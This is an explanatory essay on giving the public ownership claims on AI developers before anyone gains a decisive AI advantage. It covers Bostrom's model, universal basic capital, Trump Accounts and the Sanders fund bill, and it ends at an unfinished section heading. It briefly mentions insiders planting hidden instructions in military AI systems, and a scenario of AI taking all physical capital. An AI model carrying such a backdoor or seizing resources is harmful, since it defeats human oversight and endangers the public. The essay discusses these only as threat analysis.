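# Distributing Ownership of AI Before Anyone Gains a Decisive Advantage

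## Why distribute ownership in advance instead of promising to share

Advance distribution of AI ownership means giving a broad public recorded claims on AI, or on the companies that build it, before any one person, company or government becomes strong enough to refuse. The idea starts from a worry that if machines come to do most paid work, wages will make up less of a country's income and returns on capital (profits, rents and interest) will make up more, leaving people who own no capital with little to live on. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026), an essay for the research group Epoch AI, sorts the usual remedies into three kinds. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work at least as well as the most capable people.) A state can pay everybody cash, which is universal basic income. It can own shares through a sovereign wealth fund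 and pass on the dividends. Or it can give people income-producing assets of their own, which is universal basic capital. A state could start any of these before or after AGI arrives, and for advance distribution the timing matters as much as the amount.

### A promise and a transfer

One AI company could promise to give the public 20% of its future profits once those profits are very large, a pledge that writers on AI policy call a windfall clause. Another could transfer 20% of its shares to the public today by entering the new owners in its share register, the official list of who owns the company.

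The promise may well give the public more. Suppose each company later earns $100 billion in a year. The company that made the promise owes the public $20 billion. The company that handed over shares owes its shareholders only what its board decides to pay out. If the board pays out $40 billion and reinvests the rest, the public gets $8 billion, plus a fifth of whatever the reinvested $60 billion turns out to be worth.

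Under the promise, the public gets money only if the directors work out the profit, accept that the pledge covers it, and send the payment. After the transfer, the public is already on the share register with the founders and the investment funds, and a dividend on their class of shares goes to everyone who holds it. To leave the public out, directors would have to cancel shares, strike names from the register, or pay some holders and skip others, which a court in most countries would overturn. A contractual promise falls somewhere between, since the beneficiaries can enforce it, but they have to sue and win to get what a shareholder gets by default.

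Someone must still enforce the register. It has value because a judge will order the company to honour it, and bailiffs and police will enforce that order. A company that controlled the judges and the police could ignore the register as easily as it could ignore the pledge.

Any such scheme raises three separate questions. Has the company actually handed over the claim, or only said that it will? Does the claim keep its value while the courts still work, given that shareholders can lose out legally? And does it survive once the law no longer binds the company? Real shares could hold their value for decades under ordinary law and still become worthless once the company that issued them stops obeying courts.

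### Decisive AI advantage

A *decisive AI advantage* is a lead in AI large enough that its holder could override all opposition, including from states. The *controller* is the person, group, company or government that holds it. Researchers more often use the term "decisive strategic advantage", which *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to keep that position indefinitely.

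The argument that someone could gain a decisive advantage begins with AI that does AI research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how better systems help to design better software, chips and chip factories, which in turn yield better systems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) adds that if growth keeps speeding up, a small early lead becomes proportionally larger, even when everyone follows the same path. Suppose capability doubles every year. A developer six months ahead is then about 1.4 times as capable as its rival, and stays there. If the doubling time shrinks to one month, the same six-month lead makes it 64 times as capable. This is why Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), thinks a lead of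 "mere months could be decisive".

A state with more capable AI would still have to turn that capability into force, and nuclear weapons make that hard. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts fear advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon disagrees. In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that it is extremely hard to escape the threat of losing one's cities. Any attempt would set off countermeasures, many of them open to a state without AGI, and a state whose missiles no longer get through can smuggle a warhead into a city. An article from LawAI concludes that if AGI leaves deterrence intact, the winner of the race will not "rule the world". Other doubters expect spies to erase any lead, or point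 out that even brilliant inventions have to be procured and produced. *Demonstrating Restraint* calls it "not at all clear" that a decisive advantage will be possible. But Rendall and colleagues suggest that people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas guessing how humans might beat them.

Fearon's case seems strong for AI somewhere near human level. But it mainly concerns whether one state could conquer or coerce a nuclear-armed one, so it offers less reassurance about ownership than about national security. Few governments would risk nuclear war to protect their citizens' dividends. A government or company that could override all opposition inside one country, but none outside it, could also cancel the claims of everyone who lived there, even though it would not hold a decisive AI advantage as defined above. MacAskill and Moorhouse list a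 danger of this kind, in which insiders plant hidden instructions in the AI systems that run an army.

### The commitment problem

A *commitment problem* arises when someone has reason to make a promise now but will have no reason to keep it later, so others cannot rely on it.

An AI company today depends on engineers, customers, investors, chip suppliers and regulators, who could leave or obstruct it. Suppose (the figures are again invented) that keeping a pledge would cost the company $20 billion a year, and breaking it would cost $50 billion in lost staff, lost customers and fines. The company would then keep the pledge. But if it had a decisive AI advantage, AI systems would do the engineers' work and no regulator could fine it. Breaking the pledge would cost nothing, while keeping it would still cost $20 billion a year. Everyone can work this out in advance, and even honest founders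 cannot prove that they will still be honest, or still in charge, when the time comes.

Governments have the same trouble with each other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think a preventive war over AI particularly plausible where a rival "will not, or cannot" credibly commit itself beforehand not to use AGI for domination. (Political scientists have a formal version of the argument, which turns on shifts of power.)

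Trammell and Ho think this view may be too gloomy. Rich countries already pay large sums to people whose labour the market hardly values, above all the old, and these payments need not end. They compare the arrangement to taxation. When one rich citizen cheats, the others' taxes fund the legal system that catches him, and each of them keeps paying because the rest would punish anyone who stopped. This is a good reply for a world with many rich owners who need one another, but there would be no other owners to punish a single controller who stopped paying.

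Advance distribution happens before a company gains a decisive advantage, while it still needs other people's consent and they can ask for something in return. It does not remove the commitment problem, because it replaces a promise to pay with a promise not to take the ownership back. Much of the dispute is over whether whoever is in control would find it any harder to take back ownership than to withhold payment.

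### What an ownership claim consists of

An *ownership claim* is a recorded right to income from an asset, to votes over it, to possession of it, or to some mix of these. An ordinary share combines more than one of these rights, though people usually speak of owning it as a single thing.

An ordinary share provides income through dividends, when the board declares them, and a portion of whatever is left if the company closes and pays its debts. It also carries votes, which let the holder help elect directors and approve large changes such as a merger. One vote in a billion has almost no influence, but 20% of the votes, cast together, can change the outcome. A share does not give its holder possession of the company's assets. The company owns the data centres and the trained models, its employees hold the passwords, and a shareholder with a fifth of the shares cannot take a fifth of the chips.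 Holders also need a record of ownership to prove they have these rights. Many small investors do not appear on the company's own register, which instead lists a broker or depository that keeps a separate list of its customers.

Companies already split these parts up. The simplest case, which Trammell and Ho mention, is the non-voting share, which provides income but no vote. They rank the proposals for life after AGI by how much control each gives citizens. Under basic income, citizens influence companies only by electing the politicians who tax and regulate them. A sovereign wealth fund also lets the state vote as a shareholder, and individual shares give people votes and dividends directly. The proposal that gives citizens the most control is machinery that its citizen-owners could shut off themselves, an idea Trammell and Ho admit might sound cartoonish.

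The parts of ownership also differ in whose co-operation they need. Income needs a board that pays, votes need directors who accept the count, and a record needs an honest keeper. Possession, which an ordinary share does not include, needs the least from others, so it is the most likely source of a *fallback*, meaning what claimants could still secure for themselves if the controller refused to pay.

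### Earlier plans to spread ownership

The idea of spreading property instead of handing out relief is much older than AI. Jackson's *Property-Owning Democracy* traces its egalitarian form to republican writers of the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries and to socialist critics of capitalism in the mid-twentieth. In *Agrarian Justice*, written in the winter of 1795–96, Thomas Paine argued that the earth was once common property, that private landholding had dispossessed most people without compensation, and that landowners therefore owed the community a rent. He wanted a national fund to pay everyone, rich or poor, £15 at the age of 21 and £10 a year from the age of 50, as "not charity but a right". The fund would take a tenth of every estate at death, and about a tenth more if the heirs were distant relations or strangers. Paine estimated England's capital at £1,300 million and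 assumed that a thirtieth of it changed hands by death each year. He calculated that the fund would receive £5.67 million a year and pay out £5.35 million, leaving the remainder for the blind and lame under 50. He also warned that a right of this sort, "being neglected at first, could not be brought forward afterwards" without a revolution. To secure payment, each heir had to sign a bond for the tenth, and half the estate stood as security until the heir had paid.

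In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), the British economist James Meade explained that wages have two functions, which can conflict: they guide how much labour employers use, and they determine what workers live on. He took Mauritius, with its sugar estates and fast-growing population, as his model of the conflict. In the extreme case, where labour is so plentiful that one more worker adds nothing to output, a wage of zero maximises national income but gives all of it to property owners, while a decent wage leaves people without work. Meade thought that automation made the issue more pressing and that the main long-run remedy was to change who owns property. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *meade on property* (2018), he wrote that very steep income tax rates would discourage work, saving and risk-taking and still "would not directly equalise property". The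 philosopher John Rawls borrowed Meade's term "property-owning democracy" in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Many readers thought he was defending capitalism with a generous welfare state, a misunderstanding he later said he had encouraged, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Property-Owning Democracy*. Rawls objected that welfare-state capitalism leaves a few people in control of productive assets and, through them, much of political life.

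Others designed ways to spread ownership. Louis Kelso, an American lawyer, promoted the employee stock ownership plan. A trust borrows money to buy the employer's shares for the staff, and the company's earnings repay the loan, so workers need no savings to become owners. *Equality of Economic Opportunity Through Capital Ownership*, by Kelso and Hetter, opens with Johnnie Tillman of Watts, who told a poverty conference in 1966 that after all the spending "I'm still going to be receiving a welfare check". *A Future for Socialism* (1994), by the economist John Roemer, proposes giving every adult an equal stock of coupons that can buy only company shares. Nobody could sell the shares for cash, so the poor could not sell theirs to the rich, and the shares would return to the state at death.

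A reviewer of the philosopher Alan Thomas in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews asks how spreading property beforehand differs from redistribution, since it has to undo the results of whatever happened earlier. As a point about fairness, this seems right, since transferring 20% of a company's shares today comes at the expense of today's shareholders. But the case for acting before a controller exists depends only on the fact that courts and tax offices can still reach those shareholders, so it holds even if the two approaches are the same. Paine's commissioners and Roemer's treasury both depend on a state that can make owners comply.

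Proposals for AI must either defend that assumption or do without it. Some writers would distribute shares in AI developers among individuals. Others would give the public a collective stake, held by a state or a fund. Others would automate the payout, so that a preset rule moves the money without anyone having to decide again to send it. Some expect all three to fail against a controller.

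## The case for spreading shares in AI developers among individuals

The most direct way to distribute ownership in advance is to put shares in people's own names. In October 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, announced a fund for public purposes. Elon Musk replied, according to The National, "I recommend giving the shares directly to the public." Scott Stanford complains in an op-ed for The Information that proposals to give AI companies' shares to the government never explain how an individual citizen would get a stake, hold it or receive any money from it.

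Shares held by individuals are also politically harder to take than money in a state fund. A state fund has a single owner, and a later government can redirect its money with a single law. If 200 million people hold shares in their own names, a government has to take something from each of them, and most of them can vote.

### Bostrom's open global investment model

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Bostrom (2025) proposes letting almost anyone in the world buy shares in AI developers, rather than giving the shares away, and deterring governments from seizing them. In his fullest example, an American company called AGI Corp lists on a stock exchange and arranges its initial public offering (IPO, the first sale of shares to the public) so that a great many people get shares. The buyers include private individuals in America and abroad, sovereign wealth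 funds and charities. Foreign governments, even strategic rivals of the United States, may also buy shares, up to a ceiling that might be 20% for any one country. Ideally, organisations whose purpose is to benefit all of humanity would own a significant portion.

Every share carries a right to profits, but voting power differs by class. In Bostrom's illustration, a Class A share has one vote, a Class B share has ten and a Class C share has a thousand. Anyone could buy Class A shares. The company could reserve Classes B and C for citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI, and give some Class C shares to its founders. Bostrom would like votes as well as profits to be spread widely, but his illustrative numbers could concentrate votes heavily. If Class C made up 1% of all shares and Class A the other 99%, Class C holders would have 91% of the votes.

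The host government keeps its ordinary authority over AGI Corp. It can block a dangerous product, vet staff to prevent espionage, or halt work on more advanced models until the company meets a safety standard. But it promises not to nationalise the company, single it out for punitive taxes or force foreign shareholders to sell their shares. It repeats these promises from time to time, in statutes and treaties if it can.

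These are still promises by a government, so the commitment problem applies. Bostrom therefore adds physical obstacles to breaking them. The company could place data centres in several countries, whose governments could seize them if the US government broke its promises. It could also build a remote shut-off into its American data centres. A group of countries would each hold a cryptographic key and send signed messages at intervals, and the machines would run only while enough messages arrived. Two thirds of the countries together could therefore stop the machines, but no single country could.

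Bostrom describes one version of the model with a single AGI company and another with several, and does not choose between them. In the single-company version, friendly governments subsidise AGI Corp, restrict its competitors' access to chips and let it buy those competitors, to give it a big lead. This would help create the controller that shareholders need protection from. The version with several companies is closer to the situation in late 2026. In that version, investors can buy shares in all the contenders and so own part of whichever one wins.

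### Why wide shareholding might discourage a seizure or a race

Bostrom first argues that property law is old and that powerful people depend on it. A politician who confiscates AGI Corp's shares weakens the rules that protect everyone's property, including that of the politician's own supporters. If those supporters also own AGI Corp shares, they have a second reason to object. He compares this to how multinational companies bring in prominent local business families as co-investors when they build expensive infrastructure where the rule of law is uncertain. American defence contractors protect themselves in a similar way, by spreading factories across important political districts. An AGI company probably could not protect itself with jobs, because it would employ few people for its size and might be blamed for mass unemployment. It would need shareholders to defend it instead.

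He also expects a secret seizure of power to be harder if AI is developed by a company with outside owners than by a nationalised project. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew that the Manhattan Project existed, and Harry Truman, the vice-president, learned of it only after Roosevelt died. A listed company and the government that regulates it can each obstruct the other, and both have to work partly in the open.

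Bostrom argues that rival countries could invest in the leading company instead of racing to beat it. They would get some of the profits and votes, and their elites would have personal fortunes tied to its success. He acknowledges that the United States might refuse to export its best AI, so a rival might build its own even if it owned a good deal of AGI Corp and fully trusted the Americans to respect its shares. But he says rivals would have even stronger reasons to compete with a government project or a privately held company. He accepts that shareholding would not make them give up today, though it might be enough to change their decision if everyone came to see the race as extremely dangerous.

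The argument about seizure is the more convincing of the two. Rich and well-connected shareholders have often defended their property, while dividends from an American company would do little to calm a government that feared American weapons. But Bostrom designed nearly all of these protections to stop a state from taking the company from its owners, and they do less against managers who no longer answer to the owners or the state. He offers the model for the period before full superintelligence, and thinks people may have to rethink governance entirely after that.

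Bostrom argues for spreading shares even if AI could make a single generous owner rich enough to provide for everybody. In his example, a person who owns 1,000 galaxies gives away a thousandth of that wealth, enough for ten solar systems for every human being alive. He points out that the wealth may not materialise, that generous people may behave differently once they are that powerful, and that many people care about their position relative to others. He also thinks such a prospect is too strange to reassure anyone beforehand, whereas people can see and count shares.

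### Universal basic capital

Bostrom's model directly reaches only people with money to invest, whereas universal basic capital would give everyone assets for free. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), a survey of policies for an automated economy, describes several designs. Garman would make large firms transfer part of their market value to a public fund, which would issue every citizen an equal number of "supershares". He would tie each firm's contribution to its domestic sales so that it couldn't avoid contributing by moving abroad. Korinek and Lockwood would distribute shares in AI companies. They see this as insurance, because nobody knows how profitable AI will be, and shareholders automatically get more if it turns out to be very profitable. It might also spare governments from taxing capital so heavily that people invest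 less.

The designers of any such scheme have to decide what people will own. Shares in AI developers should do well when wages do badly, which makes them good insurance. But most people cannot tell which developer will succeed, or whether the profits will go to chip makers, data centre owners, or ordinary companies that use AI. People who own an index fund, which holds a little of every large company, don't have to guess, but they gain less if AI developers outgrow everything else.

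Any such scheme must also settle whether people can sell their shares. If they can, some may sell at a low price when they are short of money, as many Russians did with their privatisation vouchers in the 1990s. Growiec and colleagues argue that the policy would stop reducing inequality if people could transfer or accumulate holdings. Roemer's coupon scheme already ruled out both. But holders who cannot sell are unable to raise money from their shares in an emergency or get out of a failing company.

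Whether the public's shares should carry votes is harder to judge. Founders will probably part with non-voting shares more readily, so the public may get a larger part of the profits if it does not insist on votes. But non-voting shareholders depend on how others vote for their dividends to continue.

### Capital and income when machines do all the work

Growiec and colleagues compare universal basic capital with universal basic income in a simple model. An economy produces its output, Y, from physical capital, K, and from thinking, which either people, H, or AI can supply:

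Y = F(K, G(H, AI))

Physical capital includes computers and robots as well as buildings and ordinary machines. Capital and thinking complement each other, so adding much more of one without the other achieves little. While some essential tasks still need a person, human work stays scarce, and wages keep a stable share of income in the long run. Once AI can do every essential task, people are no longer necessary, and AI software can spread to all suitable hardware, so hardware becomes scarce. In the limit, capital's share of income rises to 1, while the shares that go to human work and AI software fall to 0. Income inequality then depends entirely on how unequally people own capital.

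In a hypothetical economy of ten people, one person owns all the capital, which earns $1,000 a year. If the government taxes capital income at 50% and shares the revenue equally among all ten, the owner ends up with $550 and the others with $50 each. Dividing half of the capital equally among all ten produces the same incomes. Growiec and colleagues find more generally that a basic income that rises with capital income and is funded by a capital tax spreads after-tax income just as universal basic capital does.

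The two policies differ in what happens later. Under the tax, one person still owns everything and has good reason to hide income, move capital abroad, or lobby for a basic income that grows more slowly than profits. Growiec and colleagues call this prediction speculative, though it seems reasonable. Under universal basic capital, the other nine own their part, so their income grows with the economy without a parliament having to keep raising it. It is the only policy in the survey, which covers options from land taxes to permits for building robots, that changes what people own as well as what they receive.

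The result depends on large assumptions: that AI does what humans want, that owners earn roughly what their capital contributes, and that people cannot sell their allotments or buy other people's. Growiec and colleagues set aside the scenario in which AI systems take all physical capital for themselves, because human redistribution policies would then be irrelevant. The model therefore compares two policies in a world where someone still enforces both, and it cannot show that people would keep what they own if enforcement stopped.

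It does affect which shares to hand out. If income eventually flows to hardware, a stake in a company that only makes AI software could be a poor one, although software's share of income might first rise sharply for a while. A developer that owns its own data centres would be a safer choice, and a fund that also held chip makers, robot makers and power companies would be safer still.

### Trump Accounts

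The United States already has a system that could deliver shares to individuals on a very large scale. Congress created Trump Accounts in July 2025 as retirement accounts for children, and families could contribute from 4 July 2026. At first parents had to sign up, and only about 7 million of about 73 million eligible children had joined before the Treasury dropped that requirement, according to Scripps News' *Your child may already have a Trump Account*. The Treasury began to enrol children automatically on 1 October. Six days later the White House announced nearly 70 million accounts, according to RTTNews' *Nearly 70 Million Children Now Have A Trump Account* (2026).

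Many of the accounts are empty. US citizens born from 2025 to 2028 qualify for a $1,000 seed deposit from the Treasury, but a parent or other authorised adult has to request it, even if the Treasury has already opened the account, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Accounts Draw $1B From Families and Friends* (2026). Some 27 million accounts had received money from any source by the end of October, according to a tax-office release relayed in Mundo Now's *Trump Accounts Open* (2026). That left more than 40 million with nothing. The White House counted $4.5 billion in deposits on 7 October, or about $65 per account. Philanthropists had given $2.6 billion of it, the Treasury $1.3 billion, and family and friends a little over $600 million. In late November the programme announced a total of more than $9 billion, but this included commitments, and the programme did not disclose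 how much had arrived, according to International Business Times UK.

Contributions must go into funds that track the broad US stock market. Fox Business' *'Trump accounts,' explained* notes that families cannot choose individual companies or a technology fund, and that nobody can withdraw money before the child turns 18. The Treasury estimates that a $1,000 seed with no further contributions would grow to between $3,000 and $13,800 over 18 years, according to Fox Business' *White House unveils 'Trump accounts' for children with $6.25B Dell investment*. These funds give children a stake in only part of the AI industry. Anthropic and SpaceX had not yet joined the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, when The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* appeared in November 2026, so a fund copying the index would have had no direct stake in either.

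Gifts of company shares to Trump Accounts follow different rules, which matter for any plan to give out shares in AI developers. Under temporary Treasury regulations, families cannot refuse the shares. They generally cannot sell them for five years or until the end of the year in which the child turns 17, whichever comes first, even if the company gets into financial trouble. CNBC's *If Elon Musk gifts SpaceX stock through Trump Accounts* (2026) quotes the lawyer Carolyn Schenck, who objects that the donor dictates the terms of the gift. Musk and SpaceX have pledged two SpaceX shares for every active account, according to International Business Times Australia's *Elon Musk Pledges SpaceX Shares To Every Active Trump Account*.

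The accounts show that a government can, within days, give tens of millions of people a place to hold shares. Filling those accounts is much harder, and so far private donors have done more of it than the state.

### What a tenth of an AI company comes to per person

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, at a price that valued the company at $1.5 trillion, The Straits Times reported. At that price, a tenth of the company is worth $150 billion. Divided equally, that is about $436 for each of the roughly 344 million people in the United States, or about $18 for each of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people. If the company paid out 2% of its value in dividends every year (a hypothetical rate), each American would receive just under $9 a year, or each person in a worldwide scheme about 37 cents.

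Nobody could live on that, but supporters of advance distribution are counting on growth. If Anthropic became a hundred times as valuable, the American stake would be worth about $43,600 and pay about $870 a year at the same rate. The worldwide stake would be worth about $1,830 and pay $37. Anthropic would then be worth $150 trillion, more than the world now produces in a year, and its dividends would still not replace a wage. Shares in one company could support a population only if that company paid out far more of its value or came to own much of the economy, and in the second case it might well be the controller.

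Including more companies would increase the value of each person's shares, even without growth. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were together worth $12.5 trillion at the time. A tenth of those three and of Anthropic would come to about $4,100 for each American, or $171 for each person in the world.

### Objections and replies

People without savings cannot buy shares, even in an open sale. Bostrom concedes that people in poorer countries would each have very little influence under his model, and asks what realistic alternative would give them more. He suggests that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares on their behalf and let them decide democratically how to vote those shares. The Anthropic sale gives some idea of how much individuals get in an open market without that help. The company set aside up to 20% of the offering for individual investors, according to Revell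 (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. They received about 15% of the offering, according to Bloomberg figures in Asianet Newsable's *ANT Stock Ends Lower*, after ordering at least $115 billion of shares. The shares they received were worth $12 billion to $14 billion, or less than 1% of Anthropic.

Giving shares away solves this problem, but private contributions can bring inequality back. Relatives, friends and employers can add up to $5,000 a year to a Trump Account, so ten years of full contributions would add $50,000 to the $1,000 seed. Mint's *Michael & Susan Dell put $250 in 25 million US children’s accounts* quotes Amy Matsui of the National Women's Law Center, who expects the accounts to become a tax shelter for the wealthiest. The Dells' gift of $250 to each of 25 million children, in areas where the median household income is below $150,000, offsets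 this inequality only slightly. A scheme that gave everyone the same amount and allowed no private additions would answer Matsui's objection, but it would lose the family money that Trump Accounts attract.

A national scheme also leaves out most of humanity. Bostrom uses this as an argument for his own model, since a project owned by the American state would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. He compares the two with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. If every American had an equal stake and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership around the world, which is only slightly more equal. Most people own almost nothing under either arrangement.

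Open markets have not spread shares very far either. Anthropic's underwriters put American investors first. Among individual buyers abroad, Asianet Newsable lists sales of $3 billion in Japan, $1.1 billion in Britain and continental Europe, and about $110 million in Australia, all rich places. Other governments could start their own schemes, and Mint's *Safety net cue* suggests that India give its citizens small portfolios of shares in state-owned enterprises and state-aided startups. But the most valuable AI companies are foreign, and the Indian government owns no shares in them to give out. In the model of Growiec and colleagues, income from foreign-owned capital leaves the country, so for residents that capital might as well belong to an autonomous AI. To get a share of the income, a poorer country would have to buy in while it could still afford to, or persuade a richer country to include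 its citizens.

Small shareholders find it hard to act together. Someone with $436 of Anthropic shares has no reason to study its accounts. Bostrom replies that fund managers already vote on behalf of millions of savers. Three of them, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in S&P 500 companies, and he compares this to citizens delegating power to elected politicians. But savers do not elect fund managers. They can only move their money elsewhere, which a child with a locked account may not be able to do. It would also be easier for a government or a company to silence the public's votes if three firms cast them than if 300 million people did.

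A better reply is that small shareholders may not need to organise if powerful people own the same shares. Directors who wanted to stop paying the public would then have to stop paying billionaires and pension funds too. That protection depends on how the shares are set up. If the public has its own share class, directors can try to treat it worse than the others. Bostrom's Class A could become such a class if the wealthy mostly held B and C. Even with a single class, a controller could stop all dividends and quietly compensate the few shareholders whose support still mattered.

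## The case for a public stake in AI developers

Someone with a few hundred dollars' worth of shares has little reason to vote them, and many people have no account to hold them in. A state could avoid both problems by owning a large block of shares on everyone's behalf and passing on the income. In 2026 American politicians and AI companies proposed several such plans, from a bill that would take half of every large AI company to a reported offer of 5%.

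### Why a state might hold the shares

A company can transfer shares to a government fund without having to find 344 million owners and open an account for each. A fund also covers the adults whom Trump Accounts leave out, and people born after the transfer, who would miss a one-off gift of shares to individuals. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* makes the case for including people outside the financial markets. The sums can be very large. Norway's oil fund holds more than $390,000 for each Norwegian, according to Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*

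Matrice Jacobine (2025), in *Lead, Own, Share*, considers funds that would own computing infrastructure and its supply chains as well as the companies that train AI models. This broader ownership would help if income from AI eventually flows to hardware.

A fund also casts all its votes together. If it owned the same share of every leading developer, it would gain little when one overtook another, so it could press them all to slow down at once, which scattered small shareholders could hardly do.

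### The Sanders bill

On 18 June 2026, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Earlier that month, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argued that the public should own a large part of AI because developers built it from the books, songs, code and conversations of millions of people, mostly without asking or paying them.

The bill covers any corporation or partnership that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing hardware, AI services or advanced robotics. "AI services" means developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that the Treasury would adjust as training methods improve. The bill therefore covers not only OpenAI and Anthropic but also chip makers such as Nvidia and the owners of large data centres.

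Each company would pay the tax once, in newly issued shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million and give them to the Treasury, which would then own half the company. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company. The new shares would have to match the old ones class by class. If founders hold shares with ten votes each, the Treasury would get an equal number of those. Otherwise, the founders could hand over half the profits and keep nearly all the votes.

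The bill also guards against *dilution*, the fall in an owner's percentage when a company issues new shares to others. If the company later issued 20 million shares to its staff, the Treasury's stake would drop from 50% to about 45%. The company would then have to give the Treasury another 20 million shares, bringing its stake back to 50%, or 120 million of 240 million shares. A company that underpaid would face a penalty calculated using 60% instead of 50%. It usually could not avoid these rules by moving its legal home abroad if its shareholders or managers stayed the same.

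Companies with other businesses, such as Alphabet, would have 90 days to separate their AI operations, and only the separated AI company would owe the tax. Ninety days looks very short for breaking up some of the largest companies in the world.

Seven commissioners would run the fund. The president would nominate them, and the Senate would confirm them for five-year terms. Senator Sanders' office describes the lists of candidates as bipartisan, but the Senate majority leader would draw up the lists for four seats and the Speaker of the House would draw up the lists for the other three. If one party held both chambers and the presidency, the main limit on partisan appointments would be a rule that no more than four commissioners may belong to the same party. The president could dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

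The commission would cast all the fund's votes and elect as many directors to each board as those votes allowed. With exactly half the votes, it could block any measure that needed a majority but would need another shareholder's support to pass one. Its directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, even when this reduced profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for doing so.

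The commission is not allowed to use its votes in rival companies to coordinate how they compete. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* questions whether anyone could enforce this ban when every government director has the same goals. If a court enforced it strictly, the ban might stop the commission from getting all the developers to slow down together, which could be the most useful thing a common owner could do.

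### What the fund would pay each American

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from the senator's office, estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that a 5% annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. That dividend would total $350 billion, or about $1,017 for each of 344 million people. Paying everyone $1,000 would leave almost nothing for health care, education and housing, which the bill lists as uses for the same money.

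The bill does not guarantee the payment. It authorises Congress to appropriate 5% of the fund's average value each year, less running costs, but Congress would still have to approve the spending each year and decide how much of it went directly to people. The ownership claim on AI companies would go to the Treasury rather than to individual Americans.

It is also unclear where the cash would come from. Under the bill, no payment may require the fund to sell shares. If the companies paid 1% of their value in dividends, which may be a high estimate for businesses that spend so heavily on data centres, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $203 per person. It would get the other $280 billion only if the commission chose to sell 4% of the fund's shares every year. After ten years of such sales, the fund would own about a third of each company instead of half.

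The $7 trillion estimate is also uncertain. It holds only if the AI businesses were worth about $14 trillion in June and a tax of half their shares would not frighten investors. On 5 November, after Democrats won both houses of Congress, technology and AI shares lost trillions of dollars in value as investors considered the possibility of tighter regulation, according to Business Today's *Tough regulations ahead*. The senator's office argues that if AI companies lose value, the companies would bear the losses rather than the government. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but as the owner of half of each company it would bear half of any fall in the company's value, and the annual payments would shrink accordingly.

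The bill had not become law by December 2026. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) had described it as unlikely to pass under a Republican Congress. However, Schena's *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026) reports that about seven in ten Americans in a June survey favoured making AI companies transfer half their stock to such a fund. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Senator Sanders will have to reintroduce it in January 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers. Ron Wyden, who will probably chair the Senate's tax-writing committee, has promised to make billionaires "pay their fair share", as Common Dreams' *After Failed Effort by Billionaires Like Elon Musk to Buy 2026 Midterms* reports, but that promise is not an endorsement of the fund.

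President Trump, who now promises to be "Mr. Veto", could still stop the bill. *Democrats see new momentum for plans to tax the rich* (Faler) notes that wealth taxes in general face another obstacle, because the Constitution requires Congress to divide "direct taxes" among the states by population, which a wealth tax would probably fail to do. The bill calls its levy an excise tax on AI activity, perhaps to avoid that rule, but a court might not accept the label.

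### OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund and the 5% idea

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026), a collection of policy ideas, proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in economic growth from AI. According to The Decoder, the fund would hold long-term assets in AI companies and the broader economy, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left policymakers and AI companies to work out together how to finance the fund, so the proposal did not commit OpenAI to contributing anything. By June, the company had received more than 400 responses to its ideas. In October, an Associated Press article published by Boston 25 News, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, still described the fund as a proposal.

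Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports that OpenAI has offered to donate between 1% and 5% of its equity, after more than a year of discussions with White House officials. In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Financial Times story about a broader proposal. According to that story, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was suggesting that each leading AI company give 5% to US sovereign funds. These are accounts of private talks, and the terms could easily change.

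Investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in November, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). A 5% stake would be worth $62.5 billion, or about $182 per American. If every business behind the $7 trillion estimate gave 5%, the fund would hold $700 billion, and a 5% annual payout would give each American about $100.

A company can give away its own shares if it follows its own rules and company law. But the president could not make every developer do so without an act of Congress. The Treasury also could not send income from the shares to citizens unless Congress appropriated the money, as the Constitution requires. OpenAI could therefore give shares fairly quickly, but a fund that paid everyone would need a law.

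In June, Vice President Vance indicated that the White House would support government ownership of AI stock, Schena reports, and Trump said he would meet AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public". Trump had ordered plans for a sovereign wealth fund in 2025, but his administration had made little progress by the following summer.

### The Intel stake

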